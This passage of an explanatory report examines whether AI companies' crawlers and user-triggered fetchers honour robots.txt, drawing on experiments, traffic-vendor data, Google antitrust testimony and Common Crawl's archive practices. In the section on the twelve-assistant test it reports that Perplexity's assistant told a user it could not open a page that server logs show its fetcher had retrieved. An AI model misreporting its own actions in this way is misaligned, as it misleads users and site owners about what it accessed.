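The score depends on how often a crawler requested robots.txt as well as how many pages it fetched, so 0.202 does not mean that the refusal protected a fifth of the pages. A crawler that fetched the same 798 pages but requested robots.txt 798 times would score 0.5, despite having taken just as many pages. The gaps between the bottom three crawlers may therefore partly reflect how often each one checked the file. A score of exactly 1.000 is easier to interpret, because it means the crawler requested no pages. It is more convincing if the crawler visited often, since two visits that ended at robots.txt earn the same score as two thousand.

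GPTBot scored 0.305 under the partial rule, meaning that about seven in ten of its requests went to parts of the site that were closed in the file. It then scored 1.000 under the full refusal. OpenAI's software may have handled the mixture of open and closed paths badly, or GPTBot may have worked for a while from an older copy of the file, but neither explanation is established. The partial-rule result is more relevant to a newspaper that wants to open its press releases and close its archive.

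Kim and colleagues report that compliance generally fell as the rules became stricter, although GPTBot was an exception. Bots that gather data for search-engine optimisation complied most and search engine crawlers were among the least compliant, with AI assistants and AI training crawlers in between. The fall in compliance is less informative than it looks, because the three ratios measure different things and a crawler can score well on the first by accident.

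### What the ratio picks up besides obedience

Many bots already met the crawl delay before the site introduced it. Suppose a bot makes eleven requests in the baseline weeks, and eight of the ten gaps between them are longer than the delay the site later sets. If the bot carries on in the same way, its compliance ratio under the rule is a high 0.8, even though the rule has changed nothing. The rule's effect is better measured by the change in the ratio from baseline, which here is zero.

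Some bots never fetched robots.txt, so they couldn't have been obeying it. Such a bot can still score well on the crawl-delay rule if it visits rarely, or on the partial rule if it happens to request only pages that remain open. The full ban is the hardest of the three to satisfy by chance, because a crawler has to request robots.txt and then nothing else, which few programs would do unless they had read the file.

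Scrapers that impersonate other bots are harder to deal with. A scraper can call itself GPTBot to try to get into sites that allow OpenAI's crawler, and its requests then count against the real GPTBot. Kim and colleagues think such spoofing explains some of the apparent violations by bots that otherwise comply.

Site owners usually verify a crawler by comparing the IP address of its request with the addresses its company publishes. When Liu and colleagues looked, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Common Crawl published such lists, while Anthropic, ByteDance and Perplexity did not. Two of the three crawlers at the bottom of the table, PerplexityBot and Bytespider, are therefore also among the hardest for site owners to verify.

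Spoofing biases the scores mostly in one direction. An impostor that takes pages can lower a compliant crawler's score, but it can hardly raise a noncompliant crawler's score, because it would have to visit the site only to read robots.txt. Spoofing therefore doesn't cast doubt on the three perfect scores. It could have lowered GPTBot's score to 0.305, but only if impostors were active during the partial rule and then disappeared throughout the full refusal.

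A company can also raise its crawler's score by fetching some pages under an ordinary browser's name, because those requests aren't counted in the crawler's ratio.

### Two sites that refused everyone

Liu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment for longer. They built two small websites with basic text, images and internal links. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard (*) group, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers individually by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they already controlled, such as personal homepages, and monitored visits from September 2024 to March 2025. To detect crawlers using false names, they checked visitors' IP addresses against the companies' published lists or, where a company had no list, against other people's reports of the same crawler.

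Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot obeyed robots.txt. ByteDance's Bytespider requested the file and then fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once and did not request the file. That visit came from an address belonging to OpenAI, but nobody on the research team had prompted it, and they could not explain it.

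CCBot's compliance also matters for every developer that relies on Common Crawl's archive. Meta-ExternalAgent's compliance is more surprising, because Meta had not documented whether the crawler would obey. Missing documentation is therefore not a reliable guide to how a crawler behaves, though publishers can hardly rely on compliance that Meta has never promised.

Both sites had a refusal in place, so this experiment has no baseline. Still, a crawler that follows a link to a new site, reads a file closing the site and leaves has very probably left because of the file. Limited coverage is a larger weakness. Excluding policy tokens such as Google-Extended, the researchers' list contained 21 crawlers, and 12 of them never visited. PerplexityBot was one of the 12, so there is no result here to compare with its poor score at the university.

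Five crawlers appear in both experiments, and the results agree for four of them. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot stayed away from sites that refused them entirely, and Bytespider did not. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this agreement because the experiments used different sites and methods. The results differ for Applebot, which complied fully on the two small sites but scored 0.043 at the university. Spoofing could account for part of the difference. Apple also has an unusual policy of following the rules for Googlebot when a file contains none for Applebot. A low score for Applebot therefore does not show disobedience on a site that blocks everyone except Google's search crawler.

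### Fetching a page because a user asked

Experimenters can test a user-triggered fetcher without waiting for it to visit, by asking the assistant to open a page and watching the log. The results bear on training only indirectly, through stored conversations, but these fetchers now do much of the web reading by AI companies' software.

In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to visit their two sites whose robots.txt files refused crawlers. Both assistants' fetchers requested robots.txt first and stopped when they found the refusal. Meta's documentation named Meta-ExternalFetcher as the program for such visits, but the requests came from FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent, names Meta also used when collecting training data. A site owner therefore could not use crawler names to refuse Meta's training while letting its assistant read the site.

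The results were much worse for GPT apps, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that outside developers publish in its store. Some of these apps fetch pages with their developers' own crawlers. The researchers used an automated process to ask each of the 5,000 most popular apps to open a page they controlled. After merging crawlers that shared an address or a domain, they had 23 distinct crawlers. Twenty never fetched robots.txt, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly. Only one read the file and obeyed it. An author who disallows ChatGPT-User may believe that ChatGPT can't open the page, but users can still open it through some of these apps.

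Cui, Zha and colleagues got a different result for ChatGPT itself in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. They set up a server whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory, and on 28 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server logged a request for robots.txt and then a request for the forbidden page within the same second. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that site owners could use robots.txt to refuse ChatGPT-User.

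Perhaps OpenAI changed its software in the four months between the two tests. The rules also differed: Liu and colleagues disallowed the whole site, while Cui and colleagues disallowed one directory of an otherwise open site. GPTBot showed the same pattern at the university, where it obeyed a full restriction and violated a partial one. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI's programs mishandle partial rules, but an experimenter could test this in an afternoon by giving ChatGPT-User both kinds of rules.

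Cui and colleagues also ran an indirect test on five established sites that refused ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes. They asked ChatGPT 20 questions per site about current prices or rankings. Its average accuracy ranged from 36% to 60%, which the researchers took as evidence that it had read the refused pages. This is weaker evidence than a log entry, because prices and film scores often appear on other sites and in search results, so ChatGPT could have answered correctly without opening the page.

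### Twelve assistants and a forbidden twin

The widest comparison comes from the trade press. In an undated test, Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* gave each of twelve assistants two secret addresses on a small working website. The site's robots.txt file allowed access to one page and disallowed access to the other. No other page linked to either, so any visit had to come from the assistant that had received the address. Each page also contained a unique reference number, so an assistant that repeated it must have read the page.

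Three of the twelve assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, did not fetch the forbidden twin page. The other nine did: Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi. This was one round of manual tests on one site, so the count may not hold at other times, and the result for any single assistant could be a fluke. The nine violations are still hard to dispute, because the log recorded the visits.

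The university researchers' methods would also have missed most of the nine. Mistral's fetcher used its real name and ignored the rule. Gemini's used only the name "Google", which Cui and colleagues had also seen when they used Gemini's research feature and could not find in Google's documentation. Copilot's request came from Diffbot, a scraping company, and was labelled as coming from a Chrome browser on Linux. Grok's requests for a single prompt came from 17 addresses in France, Italy, Mexico, Brazil and elsewhere, all labelled as coming from browsers on a Mac.

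A site owner can't single out a crawler that doesn't identify itself in robots.txt, because the only entry that covers it is the asterisk, which applies to every crawler not named in the file. The owner can't recognise it in the server log either, and can connect a visit to the company behind it only by using a page with a secret address. The assistant's own answer about whether it visited can be wrong. In one case, Perplexity's assistant told the user that it could not open a page that its fetcher had retrieved, according to the log.

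### Who reads the file in late 2026

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) report a more careful study of these fetchers, run from September to November 2026. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of Grok) questions about the researchers' own web pages. They mainly used paid developer interfaces and tested the consumer apps separately. Every page address carried a tag identifying the service being tested, so the researchers could recognise its requests whatever name the fetcher used.

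Anthropic's Claude-User was the only fetcher the researchers saw requesting robots.txt, and it requested the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested it. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question from more than a thousand networks, identifying itself as Mac browsers. The researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so most of the traffic did not come from data centres.

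Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their test sites allowed everything, so they could not observe whether a fetcher would ignore a restriction. The conclusion is still fairly well supported for OpenAI, because its fetcher never requested robots.txt and so could not follow the rules unless another OpenAI crawler supplied them. The evidence on xAI is weaker. The researchers identified its page requests by a tag in the URL, which requests for robots.txt don't carry, so they could have missed a robots.txt request from a fetcher that presented itself as a browser. Search Engine World did forbid access to a page in its test, and Grok fetched it anyway. The two tests also complement each other on Claude, which read robots.txt in Chen and colleagues' test and did not fetch the forbidden page in Search Engine World's.

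For ChatGPT-User the tests don't add up to a consistent record:

| Date of test | Researchers | What robots.txt refused | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | Liu and colleagues, waiting for visits | The whole site | Came once, without requesting the file |
| November 2024 | Liu and colleagues, asking ChatGPT | The whole site | Requested the file and took nothing else |
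| March 2025 | Cui and colleagues | One directory | Requested the file, then fetched a page in that directory |
| Undated | Search Engine World | One page | Left the page alone |
| September to November 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Never requested the file |

OpenAI's change of policy on ChatGPT-User explains part of this, because behavior that broke the company's promise in March 2025 would be consistent with its documentation today. PPC Land notes that Perplexity takes the same position on its user-triggered fetcher, whereas Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. Perplexity's fetcher obeyed robots.txt in the twelve-assistant test, even though the company reserves the right to ignore it. These results go out of date quickly, so a site owner can't assume that a fetcher that obeyed in a test will keep doing so.

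### Test sites and sites worth taking

A developer gives up almost nothing by obeying robots.txt on a test site. Liu and colleagues offered crawlers some basic text and images, and the standard page in the 2026 study was about 2 kilobytes long. A newspaper's archive or a large forum is worth far more to a company that trains models, so the company has more reason to fetch it under another name. Perfect obedience on a test site shows that a crawler's software can read a refusal and act on it, but it is weaker evidence about sites whose content developers value. The university site is more realistic because it was a working site with heavy traffic, but it is only one site, and it isn't a publisher whose articles developers pay for.

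Test pages are also unusual in that each exists at only one address. If GPTBot doesn't fetch such a page, OpenAI probably doesn't have it. A newspaper article has syndicated and archived copies, as the ferry timetable story did, and an experimenter who monitors one server can't see whether crawlers fetch those copies.

Outsiders normally cannot see what a company does with a page after fetching it either, but Chen and colleagues found a way to test whether it keeps a copy. Websites can send a header called Cache-Control, which states whether and for how long a recipient may reuse a copy of the page. The header is much older than any AI preference signal, but like a refusal of training, it concerns what happens after the fetch. The researchers served the same page under 19 different settings of this header. They asked each service about the page, then asked for a different code hidden in it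 2.5 to 80 minutes later. If the service gave the right code without requesting the page again, it had kept a copy.

The header made no difference for OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI's service answered from its stored copy for about 30 minutes and then fetched the page again. xAI's service never fetched a page a second time during the test, even when the header was "no-store", which means recipients should not keep a copy. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all used pages fetched for one customer to answer another.

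Anthropic's service also ignored the header until 15 October 2026. From 17 October it fetched "no-store" pages afresh for every question, but it kept reusing pages marked "private", which a cache shared between users should not store. The researchers could detect this because they had planted the codes themselves and could ask for them again within minutes. They could not have used the log to check for training this way, because a company can train on a stored copy without visiting the site again.

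## Server logs and network data

Most of the evidence from sites whose content AI developers want comes from companies that monitor web traffic as part of their business. One of them, TollBit, has published reports since early 2025. It gives publishers free software that counts AI bot visits, sells AI companies licensed access to the publishers' pages, and offers publishers a paywall that blocks bots that haven't paid. A finding that AI bots ignore robots.txt therefore helps TollBit sell its other products.

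### TollBit's count of forbidden requests

TollBit counts requests in which a bot, under its own name, fetches a page that robots.txt disallows for it. In the first edition of *State of the Bots*, which covers the last quarter of 2024, the company recorded 294,102,061 requests from AI bots across its network. Of these, 9,713,100 (3.3%) reached disallowed pages.

The share then rose quickly. TollBit put it at 12.9% for the first quarter of 2025 in TollBit's *AI Scraping Is On The Rise* (2025), and at 13.26% in the second-quarter edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots*. By the last quarter of 2025 it was 30%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. For the first half of 2026, Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц*, gives about 15% overall and 54% for ChatGPT-User on European sites. These percentages do not all have the same denominator:

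| Period | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | All requests from AI bots that gave their names |
| January to March 2025 | 12.9% | "Bots", in TollBit's wording, but probably their requests |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | All requests from AI bots |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | All requests from AI bots |
| October to December 2025 | 42% | Requests from ChatGPT-User only |
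| January to June 2026 | About 15% | AI bots' requests to European and North American sites, or page fetchers on European sites |
| January to June 2026 | 54% | ChatGPT-User on European sites, as a share of recorded cases or possibly of sites |

The last two rows are uncertain because press accounts disagree. Darth Sahara describes the 15% in "The Bad Bots", an edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots*, as a share of all AI bots' requests. That would mean the overall rate had halved since late 2025. PPC Land describes it as the share of page-fetching agents that reached disallowed addresses on European sites, which cannot be compared with the earlier figures.

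PPC Land also reports that ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. If the 54% is also a share of sites, it is a poor measure of how often the bot requested disallowed pages, because a site that received one forbidden request in six months would count as much as one that received a million.

Even the better-defined shares depend on how many sites disallow a bot, as well as on whether the bot complies. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and visits 100 sites equally often. If ten of the sites disallow it, 10% of its requests are forbidden. If 30 disallow it in the next quarter, its share triples, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A bot that no site disallows has a share of zero, even if it would ignore a rule against it. PPC Land makes this point about newer agents such as Claude-User, which only 9% of European sites disallow.

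Publishers were adding refusals throughout this period, which probably caused part of the rise. TollBit could separate the two effects by following a fixed group of sites whose rules stayed the same, as it did when it measured the growth of AI traffic in 2024.

Some forbidden requests also come from crawlers that haven't yet been updated to follow a new rule. TollBit notes that most developers allow themselves 24 to 72 hours to respond to a change. As an example, imagine 100 sites that each receive one request a day, ten of which add a refusal halfway through a 92-day quarter. If the bots comply after three days, they make 30 forbidden requests out of 8,770, or about 0.3%. Delay could account for some of the 3.3% in 2024, but hardly for rates of 13% or 30%.

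### Training crawlers in the same data

The overall share is a poor guide to what enters training data because it combines training crawlers with programs that fetch pages to answer questions. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls on TollBit's network fell by about 15%, while fetches to answer questions rose by about 33%. ChatGPT-User, which makes fetches of this kind, broke the rules more often than the average bot, so the growth in these fetches probably raised the overall share even if no individual bot broke the rules more often than before.

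ByteDance's Bytespider, at 48%, is the clearest case of a training crawler among the bots with the highest rates in early 2026. PPC Land lists it with the page fetchers, but TollBit's own directory classes it as a training crawler. Its poor result is consistent with the controlled experiments.

In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit named ByteDance, OpenAI, Meta, Perplexity and Amazon, but not Anthropic, as companies whose crawlers sometimes bypassed refusals. OpenAI may be listed only because of ChatGPT-User. Amazon's inclusion is harder to explain, since Amazonbot obeyed full refusals in both university experiments. Possible explanations are other crawlers posing as Amazonbot, or rules that closed only part of a site.

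TollBit's regional figures provide some evidence that refusals reduce training crawls. Only 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites disallowed GPTBot in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 52.5% of its American sites, and the Asia-Pacific sites received more than three times as many AI requests on average. Much of the excess came from training crawlers. TollBit suggests that the difference in refusals is one likely cause. But European sites refused GPTBot slightly less often than American ones and still received 27% fewer AI requests, so something else also affects the totals. The publishers in each region may differ in size, language or subject.

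The measured share of AI traffic that is for training also depends on whose customers are in the sample. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the cybersecurity company HUMAN Security in which training crawlers make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, although their share is shrinking. On TollBit's network, bots fetching pages for answers had already overtaken training crawlers in early 2025. TollBit works largely with publishers, and national news sites on its network received almost five answer fetches for every request from a training crawler.

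### A vendor with a very different number

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* puts compliance at 98.5%, based on more than 5,000 websites. One of Known Agents' products automatically writes and updates robots.txt files, so the company benefits if customers believe that bots obey them. TollBit benefits if publishers believe that robots.txt isn't enough. Each company's figure suits its product, but that doesn't mean either figure is false.

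The two figures may be compatible, because Known Agents includes every kind of bot. Search engines and search-optimisation tools account for over 40% of the bot traffic it records, and AI assistants for only 3.8%. If the other 1.5% is a share of requests, and AI assistants made every request that broke the rules, about 39% of the assistants' requests would be violations (1.5 ÷ 3.8), close to TollBit's 42% for ChatGPT-User. The violations are probably more spread out than that, but the calculation shows that a compliance figure for all bots is a poor guide to how any one of them behaves.

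### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare alleged that Perplexity kept fetching pages from sites that had refused its declared crawlers, and that some of this traffic was not identified as Perplexity's. After customers complained, Cloudflare set up new websites that refused all bots and asked Perplexity's assistant about them. The assistant answered with details from the pages. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

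Perplexity rejected the allegation. A spokesperson called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch and said its screenshots showed no access to content. In a longer reply, the company accused Cloudflare of mistaking traffic from an outside browser service for Perplexity's own. It also argued that its assistant visits a page only when a user's question requires it, and does not store the page or train on it.

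Cloudflare does have a commercial interest, since it offers websites tools for blocking bots and had announced a scheme for charging AI crawlers a month earlier. The misattribution argument also has some force against Cloudflare's estimate of how much undeclared traffic came from Perplexity, because the origin of such traffic is hard to establish. It is weaker against Cloudflare's test, because it doesn't explain how Perplexity's assistant knew what was on brand-new pages that refused all bots. Perplexity's argument about users would justify the visits rather than disprove them.

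TollBit found in 2024 that, over two quarters, PerplexityBot made 937 requests to one publisher's site, while Perplexity's links sent the site 7,203 visitors. TollBit considers undeclared fetching the most plausible explanation for the gap. But Perplexity could also have used one stored copy in many answers, or linked to pages without fetching them in full, since its published policy allowed it to index the headline and a short summary of a blocked page.

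### Does robots.txt apply when a user asks?

Perplexity defends itself by distinguishing automatic crawling from visits that a user requests, and OpenAI now makes the same distinction. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, connects TollBit's 2026 findings with OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT-User. PPC Land notes that OpenAI removed its earlier promise to comply on 9 December 2025. The promise therefore still stood for about ten of the thirteen weeks covered by TollBit's 42% figure.

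Google takes a similar position on Google-Agent, which it added to its list of user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. Anthropic makes no such exception for Claude-User.

The case for an exception is that web browsers also request pages for a person, and nobody expects them to check robots.txt first. Koster's standard addresses automatic crawlers, which move through a site on their own schedule. If readers may open an article, it seems strange to forbid them from asking a program to open and summarise it. A strict rule could also stop people from using software that makes pages easier to read.

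Publishers who object point out that an assistant can replace the reader's visit. TollBit gives the example of an assistant that reads five media sites to answer one question, so the user has no need to open any of them. The sites pay to serve the pages but earn no advertising or subscription revenue from the assistant's visits. An owner who disallows ChatGPT-User by name has also made a specific, clear request. If Anthropic's fetcher can check robots.txt before visiting, other companies' fetchers presumably could too.

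The comparison with a browser is weaker when a company reuses the page for other users, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Chen and colleagues' tests. TollBit had already seen both companies do this in 2025. Gemini kept a separate copy for each user for about 15 minutes, which is closer to how a browser works.

In TollBit's test, Claude's fetcher checked robots.txt before its first visit, but 16 days later Claude was still answering different users from the same old copy of the page. The page was open to all fetchers. If TollBit had added a refusal on the second day, Claude would probably have kept using the old copy, because its fetcher never returned to the site.

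The exception is therefore easier to defend when the company discards a page after one answer than when it keeps and shares the page. It affects training only if the company later trains on stored pages or on conversations that contain them. The immediate problem for site owners is that OpenAI treats its search crawler and its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, differently. If a site refuses both, it disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from plain navigational links, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages.

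### One request in 667

ScalePost, which analyses publishers' visibility in AI products, tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days in autumn 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests to these properties, and that only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. This low share seems to mean that the crawlers hardly ever checked what the sites allowed.

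At 0.15%, a billion requests include 1.5 million for robots.txt, or one for about every 666 other requests. A crawler doesn't have to fetch the file before every page, because it can store a copy and check each address against it. Under Koster's standard, crawlers should not normally use a stored copy for more than 24 hours. One request a day can therefore properly cover hundreds or thousands of page requests.

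Consider two crawlers that each request robots.txt in the morning and then fetch 666 pages from the same site:

| | Requests for robots.txt | Permitted pages | Forbidden pages | Share for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler A | 1 | 666 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Crawler B | 1 | 0 | 666 | 0.15% |

Crawlers A and B have identical ratios, even though A obeyed every rule and B broke one with every page it fetched. On a site that disallows all crawling, a compliant crawler would request only robots.txt, so its ratio would be 100%. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much of each site is open to crawlers.

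The 1.5 million requests for robots.txt average 30,000 for each of the 50 properties, or 1,000 a day. That is far more than the four companies would need if each of their crawlers read one file per property once a day. Some properties may have many subdomains, each with its own robots.txt, and a company's machines may not share their stored copies, which could explain the difference. But a high average doesn't show that every program reads the file. ChatGPT-User never did in Chen and colleagues' tests that same autumn.

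To measure compliance, ScalePost would have to compare each crawler's page requests with the rules in force at the time. Its logs may well contain the necessary entries, but the 0.15% figure is not based on them.

### What the logs miss

TollBit's compliance figures cover only bots that identify themselves. In the last quarter of 2024, its average site received 2.06 million requests from declared AI bots and another 1.89 million from undeclared scrapers, excluding search-optimisation bots. Some of these scrapers may have been unrelated to AI. If many were collecting data for AI, the compliance figures leave out a large part of that collection, probably the part least likely to respect a refusal.

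Blocking may also push collection into this hidden traffic. Akamai, which sells defences against bots, observes that scraper activity often rises when sites block AI bots, because demand for the data remains. GPTBot's record could therefore improve while AI companies continued to get the same pages by other means. However, Akamai doesn't identify who buys the scraped data, so its observation doesn't show that the companies whose crawlers were blocked caused the increase.

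Some scrapers collect pages to sell. TollBit (2026), which maintains an index of these vendors, reports that many do not follow robots.txt by default. Even when a vendor's bot is named in the log, the site owner can't tell who will receive the page. A developer may buy the data months later, or download it free from Common Crawl. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, called the shared training token "window dressing" partly for this reason. According to Abu-Fadel, he complained that the four companies backing it have not promised to avoid data from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl.

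Server logs also don't record what happens to a page after the server sends it. TollBit saw unusually heavy crawling by GPTBot from late May to the end of June 2025, and thinks such bursts probably collect data for particular training runs. The timing makes that plausible, but OpenAI could have discarded any given page as duplicate or low-quality text before training.

A server log with no visits from the developer's crawler is also inconclusive, because the developer may have trained on a copy from another address, as with the Harbour Gazette's ferry article.

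## Records of what entered training data

AI developers keep records of what they train on but publish very little from them. A few records have come out in American courts, and some open projects have documented their data in detail. These records are better evidence of training compliance than server logs because they concern what a developer did with a page after obtaining it. In several cases, developers removed material in bulk because its owners had opted out of training, but the same material, or material that no signal covered, could still reach a model another way.

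### Half of one Google dataset

The most specific figure comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. At the remedies hearing on 2 May 2025, Justice Department lawyer Diana Aguilar produced an internal Google document from August 2024 about Gemini and generative AI in search. It listed 160 billion tokens of text (a token is a short word or part of one), of which Google had removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, confirmed to Judge Amit Mehta that opt-outs had removed 50%, according to a Bloomberg report that Deccan Herald published as *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

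This is strong evidence that Google applied refusals before training. Google called Collins as a witness, and the number came from a Google document. Because Google-Extended does not affect crawling, the company had to filter out text it already held.

The 160 billion tokens in the document were probably one component or a sample of Gemini's training data, so the testimony doesn't establish that Gemini lost half of its web text. Apertus, an open Swiss model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many, and Gemini's full training set is presumably at least as large. The share removed is far higher than surveys of websites would predict. Either the collection relied heavily on publishers that refuse, or Google counted opt-outs more broadly than those surveys did. Nothing in the testimony suggests that Google also looked for copies of the refused text at other addresses.

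### What the opt-out left to Google Search

Collins also confirmed a large exception to the opt-out. Aguilar asked whether Google's search organisation, once it had the Gemini model, could train on data that publishers had opted out. "Correct — for use in search," Collins answered. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025), the opt-out covers work by DeepMind, but other parts of the company can train the model further for their own products.

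Google can still train a model on an article whose publisher has opted out through Google-Extended. The search crawler fetches the article, and DeepMind leaves it out when training Gemini. The search team then takes the finished model and can train it further on data that includes the article. That team's models produce the summaries in AI Overviews.

The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) gives transcript references for each step. The department wrote it to persuade the judge, so its wording is not neutral, but most of these references are to Google's own witnesses. It cites Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, as saying that the search team still fine-tunes its models on refused content. How much of that content the team uses is unknown. When Aguilar asked how much more data Search had than DeepMind had trained on, Collins could not say.

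Google might defend itself by citing the search exception in the IETF's draft vocabulary, but that exception does not cover summaries. A site that used the vocabulary to refuse training therefore seems to have refused this use too.

According to the Justice Department's filing, Google discussed in April 2024 whether to give publishers more detailed options for refusing training and grounding for its generative search product, and decided to keep its existing controls. An internal document recommended updating the public documentation quietly. It advised staff, "Do not say this opts them out of training", so that Google could avoid explaining how Gemini's training differed from that of the search product. Bloomberg Law's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options in AI Search* (2025) adds that Google thought giving publishers a choice would make training search models too complicated,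 and that it called its position a "hard red line".

The Justice Department treats this as deliberate ambiguity, but the instruction could also have been meant to stop staff from promising more than the control delivered. Either way, a publisher was unlikely to learn of the exception from Google's documentation, and could avoid it only by leaving Google Search. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that this would be "economically prohibitive" for most publishers, because Google supplies most of their traffic. OpenAI competes with Google, but his point is hard to dispute.

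In September 2025, Judge Mehta declined to make Google offer publishers more choice, reasoning in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) that such an order would have no connection to the conduct that had broken antitrust law. The decision did not change the practice Collins had described, and the switch Google later introduced for AI features in Search does not cover training. In June 2026, *DCN’s media industry must reads* (Manafy, 2026) highlighted a Digiday headline that describes Google's AI opt-out as a choice publishers "can't safely use".

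### Common Crawl's new captures

Google could filter its text because it had crawled the pages itself and knew which sites had refused. Developers that use Common Crawl depend on what the archive collected and what it recorded about each site. The Mozilla Foundation describes Common Crawl as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. According to the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix.

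Telling Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, not to crawl a site reduces what enters the archive. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry and checked which of them Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026. Of the 7,787 domains that responded, 2,010 had been recorded and 5,777 had not. CCBot was blocked by 0.35% of the recorded domains, compared with 2.75% of the unrecorded ones.

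Lawenda calls this result "close to definitional", since a crawler that obeys a block cannot record the site. It is still a useful check on Common Crawl's claim to honour robots.txt. Converting the percentages back into approximate numbers of sites gives an idea of how much difference a block makes:

| | Recorded by Common Crawl | Missing | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that block CCBot | 7 | 159 | 4% |
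| All other sites | 2,003 | 5,618 | 26% |

The archive would have recorded about 44 of the 166 blocking sites if they had been as likely to enter it as the rest. It recorded about seven, and some of those may have added the block after CCBot's visit. The blocks therefore seem to have kept out around 37 sites, or 0.5% of the sample. Sites that refused AI training without naming CCBot were about as common on the list as off it, which supports the idea that the rule against CCBot caused the shortfall.

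This is only a rough estimate. Sites that block crawlers tend to be more popular, so Common Crawl might have recorded more than a quarter of them if they had allowed it. On the other hand, 46 of the 47 sites in the sample that used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt were missing, and Cloudflare can also stop crawlers in its network, so an access control may account for some of the apparent obedience to the signal. Common Crawl also missed 74% of the sites that did not block it, so a Slovak site's absence from the archive usually doesn't show that its owner refused anything.

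### Its old captures

Publishers who want earlier captures deleted have to ask Common Crawl. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but the articles were still in its files. Reisner found no sign that Common Crawl had altered any of its content files since 2016. The archive's public search tool nevertheless returned "no captures" for some of these publishers.

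Reisner also reported that the archive held large numbers of paywalled articles. Many news sites send the full text to every visitor, then use code in the browser to hide it from people who haven't subscribed. CCBot doesn't run that code, so it saves the complete article.

Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*, denying that it had lied to publishers and saying that CCBot obeys robots.txt, identifies itself, and never logs in to a site or goes "behind paywalls". This is compatible with Reisner's account of how the articles got into the archive. If a server sends the whole text to anyone who requests it, CCBot can collect it without evading anything, although the publisher plainly didn't intend non-subscribers to read it.

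Skrenta conceded much of the factual point about removal. Common Crawl stores pages in a format it treats as unchangeable, and he said it could not edit the files without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. A developer who downloads the files in bulk still receives the articles. Skrenta also said that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works and does not confirm removal. That may be accurate, but a publisher who saw this result for its own articles would naturally believe they were gone.

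An archive can publish a new version of a file without some records, so "cannot" probably means that Common Crawl considers this too costly or disruptive. In a cease and desist letter in June 2026, the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next accused Common Crawl of confirming removals and later saying that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented them (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. Bloomberg Government's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had joined a similar effort that April. The News/Media Alliance also wanted new safeguards to stop AI companies from using publishers' material already in the archive, according to its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl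 Over Unauthorized Use of Content*.

Common Crawl offers developers one way to respect these requests. In September 2025 it began to publish every legal opt-out it had received, explaining that many users of its data did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). The list now includes the BBC, the Guardian, Reuters and, under a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, more than 900 news websites. A developer could check its downloaded pages against the list and delete the articles that Common Crawl has left in its files, but Common Crawl's announcement doesn't require anyone to do so.

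### Applying new refusals to old pages

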